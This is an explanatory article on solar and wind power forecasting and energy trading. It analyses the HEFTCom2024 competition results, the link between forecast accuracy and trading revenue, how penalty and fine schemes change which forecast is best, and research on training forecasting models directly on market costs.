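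Team SVK won both tracks. It trained boosted trees on the pinball loss at all nine quantile levels, separately for wind and solar and for each of three weather forecasts, then combined the results with linear quantile regression. Its average pinball loss was 22.18 MWh, against 23.18 for the runner-up, UI BUD. UI BUD's loss was 1% lower between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., but SVK's was much lower at night, when wind was the only source. The score combines wind and solar, so it can't be used to determine which team had the best solar forecast.

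Pinball loss grows only in proportion to the error, but it has no upper limit, so a single extreme error can dominate the average. The team ProbProfit submitted an extremely inaccurate 0.4 quantile for one half-hour, which raised its average pinball loss over the three months from 29.47 MWh to 2.6 billion. Its trading revenue was unaffected because the bid was a separate number.

### Forecast rank and trading rank

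The four best forecasters were also the four best traders, in a slightly different order. The correlation between the forecasting and trading rankings was 0.91 across the 24 finishers and 0.74 among the 13 best forecasters, whose scores were closer together.

| Team | Pinball loss (MWh) | Forecasting rank | Revenue (£m) | Trading rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 1 | 88.88 | 1 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 2 | 88.07 | 4 |
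| Rnt | 24.64 | 3 | 88.29 | 2 |
| GEB | 25.16 | 4 | 88.18 | 3 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 6 | 85.71 | 13 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 | 12 | 87.64 | 7 |

Browell and colleagues fitted a line relating revenue to pinball loss for the better teams, excluding LSEG as an outlier. Each 1 MWh reduction in pinball loss was associated with £0.18 million more revenue (95% interval 0.11 to 0.25). For a team in the middle of this table, a 10% better forecast would be worth about £0.45 million, or 0.5% of revenue. Better forecasters may also be better traders, so the slope probably overstates the revenue gained from improving the forecast alone.

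Rnt came second in trading although it usually bid its median forecast. It used its own AI weather model, while most rivals relied on the same public forecasts. The imbalance price depends partly on the errors of everyone forecasting British wind. A team whose errors differ from most other forecasters' more often has a surplus when the system is short of power, and gets a good price for it. Rnt's imbalance was on the profitable side of the market in 48.9% of half-hours, about two percentage points more than for other teams that bid their medians. Pinball loss and other accuracy scores can't measure this advantage, because it depends on other people's forecasts.

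Other teams deliberately bid above or below their forecasts to profit from the difference between the two prices. Only SVK, GEB and Ihubex earned over £500,000 more this way than they would have by bidding their median forecasts. Going by the slope of the line, a 10% better forecast would add less than that. *The HEFTCom2024 winning model* (Olauson, Viotti and Huss, 2026), written by team SVK, attributes the team's trading win mainly to forecast accuracy, though SVK also earned more than the trend among its rivals would predict.

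Strategic bidding carried risk. Ihubex sold 4% more energy than the portfolio produced, and it lost at least £818 in each of its worst 5% of half-hours, compared with £43 for Rnt.

Bidding a perfect forecast of output in every half-hour would have earned £92.0 million, only about £3 million more than SVK did. Knowing the prices as well would have raised this to £105.2 million.

### A market that rewards the mean

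The competition's revenue formula for a half-hour was

R = x × p + (y − x) × [s − 0.07(y − x)],

where x is the bid, y the output, p the day-ahead price and s the actual imbalance price. The organisers estimated from past data that each MWh of surplus lowers the imbalance price by about £0.07. Multiplying out gives

R = sy + (p − s)x − 0.07(y − x)².

The last term is a squared error. If the output has mean μ and variance σ², its expected value is −0.07[σ² + (x − μ)²], so expected revenue is highest at

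best bid = μ + (expected value of p − s) / 0.14.

A trader should therefore start from the mean and sell about 7 MWh more for every pound by which the day-ahead price is expected to exceed the imbalance price. The competition scored forecasts on nine quantiles in one track and rewarded the mean in the other. Browell and colleagues treat the median as an approximation to the mean, and many teams bid it. When the two prices are expected to be equal, bidding the median m instead of the mean μ lowers expected revenue by 0.07 × (μ − m)² pounds per half-hour. A gap of 10 MWh costs £7, and a gap of 50 MWh costs £175.

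Team GEB trained LightGBM on pinball loss for the forecasting track and, because of the squared term, trained it again on squared error for trading (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*). The team later compared the two forecasts on six months of 2023 and on the competition period. In some versions, they shifted the bid according to the average price difference at that time of day over the previous two months.

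| Bid | Revenue, Feb–Jul 2023 (£m) | Revenue, competition period (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 305.94 | 87.62 |
| Forecast trained on squared error | 306.26 | 87.63 |
| Median, shifted for prices | 307.22 | 88.00 |
| Squared-error forecast, shifted for prices | 307.26 | 88.00 |

Changing the loss raised revenue by 0.10% in 2023 and 0.01% in 2024, and by even less once the bids allowed for prices. The increase agrees with the formula, but Pu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated training runs, and differences this small could be chance. The 2024 gain is £10,000 over 4,320 half-hours, or about £2 each. A gap of 6 MWh between the mean and the median would cost the same amount, on a portfolio that could produce up to 1,800 MWh per half-hour. Allowing for prices raised revenue by over 0.4% in both periods.

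The gap may be small because this was a large portfolio of both wind and solar. Adding independent wind errors to solar errors makes the distribution of the total error more symmetric, and so does spreading the panels over a whole region. A single solar plant in fog would have a larger gap relative to its size, though its imbalance would also move the market price less.

### Fines that start at a threshold

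Grid operators in some countries fine plants whose forecasts are too far off, instead of settling imbalances at market prices. There is often no fine below a certain error, which changes the best forecast again.

Suppose an operator ignores misses of up to 20 MW by the 100 MW plant and charges €30 for each MWh beyond that. In the noon hour the best forecast is 60 MW. If the sun comes out, the miss is exactly 20 MW and costs nothing, and if the fog stays, the miss is 36 MW, of which the operator charges for 16. The table compares this fine with the dual-price penalty above and with a squared cost like the competition's, written in euros:

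| Forecast or bid | MAE (MW) | Dual-price penalty (€) | Squared cost (€) | Fine beyond 20 MW (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 MW | 39.2 | **392** | 154 | 756 |
| 60 MW | 24.8 | 464 | 46.8 | **144** |
| 63.2 MW (mean) | 23.5 | 470 | **46.1** | 173 |
| 80 MW (median) | **16.8** | 504 | 66 | 324 |

The forecast with the lowest MAE incurs more than twice the lowest fine. With a flat fine of €1,000 for any error above 20 MW, every forecast from 60 to 100 MW would avoid the fine in sunshine and incur it in fog. All of them would have an expected cost of €300, even though a forecast of 100 MW has an MAE of 36.8 MW, so greater accuracy within that range would not reduce the expected cost.

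### When matching the metric pays

In 1993, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, which error metrics measure, from its value, the benefit to its users. According to *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), forecasters still have no standard procedure for measuring value. Two solar studies have tested whether matching a point forecast to the metric used to score it, which improves quality, also improves value, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

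Yang and Kleissl took ensemble forecasts of irradiance from the European weather centre and reduced each ensemble to the number that suits a given metric, such as the mean for RMSE. These forecasts were always more accurate than the "best-guess" forecasts on every metric used, but in many scenarios they were worth less under the operators' penalties. Value did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy. The result depended on what triggered a penalty and how the operator calculated it.

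Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Economics of physics-based solar forecasting in power system day-ahead scheduling*, matched forecasts in the same way. They simulated day-ahead scheduling on a modified version of a standard test network with 30 connection points, with solar panels and a battery added. They found large savings for both the operator, which needed less reserve, and plant owners, who paid smaller penalties. Yang and Kleissl co-wrote the paper, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.

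The studies differ mainly in how they converted errors into money. The first varied the penalty scheme and found that matching a forecast to a metric helped under some schemes but not others. The second measured the costs of running one simulated grid, where smaller errors directly reduced the reserve that the operator had to hold. Its savings are consistent with the first study's finding that matching can be beneficial. Matching guarantees only the lowest expected value of the chosen metric, so it guarantees the lowest expected cost when the cost follows the same formula. The fine in the last column above does not follow the formula of either MAE or RMSE.

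The studies also forecast different quantities. Yang and Kleissl worked with irradiance, while Wang and colleagues reduced the ensemble to a single irradiance and then converted it to power with a physical model. Median irradiance converts to median power as long as more sunlight never means less power. Mean irradiance converts to mean power only if the relation is a straight line, which it is not when panels heat up or an inverter reaches its limit. A forecaster who needs mean power should convert every member of the ensemble first and then average the results.

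*Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) found a similar mismatch in electricity price forecasting. The study simulated a company that uses a battery to buy power in the cheapest hour of the day and sell it in the most expensive. Quantiles of the price forecast set the most it will pay and the least it will accept. Each day the company used whichever of nine models had scored best over the previous 30 days, and the study compared several scores for choosing the model. Choosing by how often the quantiles used in the two trading hours were on the right side of the price earned the most per MWh for almost every width of interval. It beat every version of pinball loss, including one calculated on exactly the quantiles that the company traded on. Whether a trade goes through depends on which side of the limit the price is, as with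 a flat fine, whereas pinball loss also counts how far the price is from the limit.

### Training on the cost itself

If the cost formula is known, a developer can train on it directly. Pu and colleagues tried this after the competition. In their setting, the money lost relative to the best possible bid is 0.07 × (error in the bid)². The bid combines a forecast of output with a forecast of the price difference, so errors in the two can cancel. A small neural network trained on this combined loss earned £307.75 million in 2023 and £88.12 million in the competition period. That was about 0.15% more than their best method with separately trained forecasts, even though some of the individual forecasts were less accurate.

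Dual-price markets have a ready-made cost-based loss, pinball at level a/(a + b). Dhingra, Carcangiu and colleagues (2026), in *Price-aware artificial intelligence for market-aligned photovoltaic power nowcasting*, built a different one for Italy, where settlement is moving from hourly to 15-minute intervals. They assumed constant costs of €150 for each MWh forecast but not produced and €100 for each MWh produced but not forecast, which corresponds to a level of 100/250 = 0.4. Their loss is a smooth curve with a steeper side for over-forecasting. They trained three kinds of recurrent network, once on squared error and once on this loss, to predict the output of one 245 W panel in Milan 15 minutes ahead. The test covered the whole of 2025:

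| Forecast | RMSE, squared error (W) | RMSE, cost-based loss (W) | Cost, squared error (€/MWh) | Cost, cost-based loss (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 20.98 | 21.16 | 20.27 | 18.91 |
| GRU | 20.71 | 21.05 | 19.59 | 18.64 |
| Locally recurrent network | 16.75 | 14.61 | 11.37 | 10.47 |

Persistence forecasts cost €23.12 per MWh. The paper's headline saving of 54.72% is for the last network, trained on the cost-based loss, relative to persistence. The same network trained on squared error saved 51%, so the choice of network accounts for most of the gain. The cost-based loss lowered costs by 5 to 8% relative to squared error, which was at most €0.37 over the year for this panel.

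As the bidding rule predicts, the LSTM and GRU forecasts moved down by 1 to 2 W on average, and their costs fell while their RMSE rose slightly. But the locally recurrent network's average error stayed near zero and its RMSE fell by 13%, so the new loss seems to have made it easier to train without shifting its forecasts towards a lower quantile. Dhingra and colleagues report one result for each combination, so it is unclear how much of this another training run would reproduce.

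Their loss is also less asymmetric than the market costs it represents. Because the curve is smooth at zero, it penalises small errors in either direction almost equally. For an error of 10% of the panel's rated power, it penalises over-forecasting only about 6% more than under-forecasting, although the assumed market cost is 50% higher. When the researchers scaled the loss down, which makes it even more symmetric, the GRU behaved almost as if they had trained it on squared error. Pinball loss at 0.4 would have kept the assumed ratio for errors of every size, but they did not test it.

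The assumed costs matter more than the shape of the curve. The €150 appears to be the full price of buying the missing energy. A producer who sold that energy in advance would have received the selling price for it, which the study also sets at €150, so the two payments would cancel. Then b in the bidding rule would be zero, the level would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the most profitable forecast would be the highest output the panel could produce.
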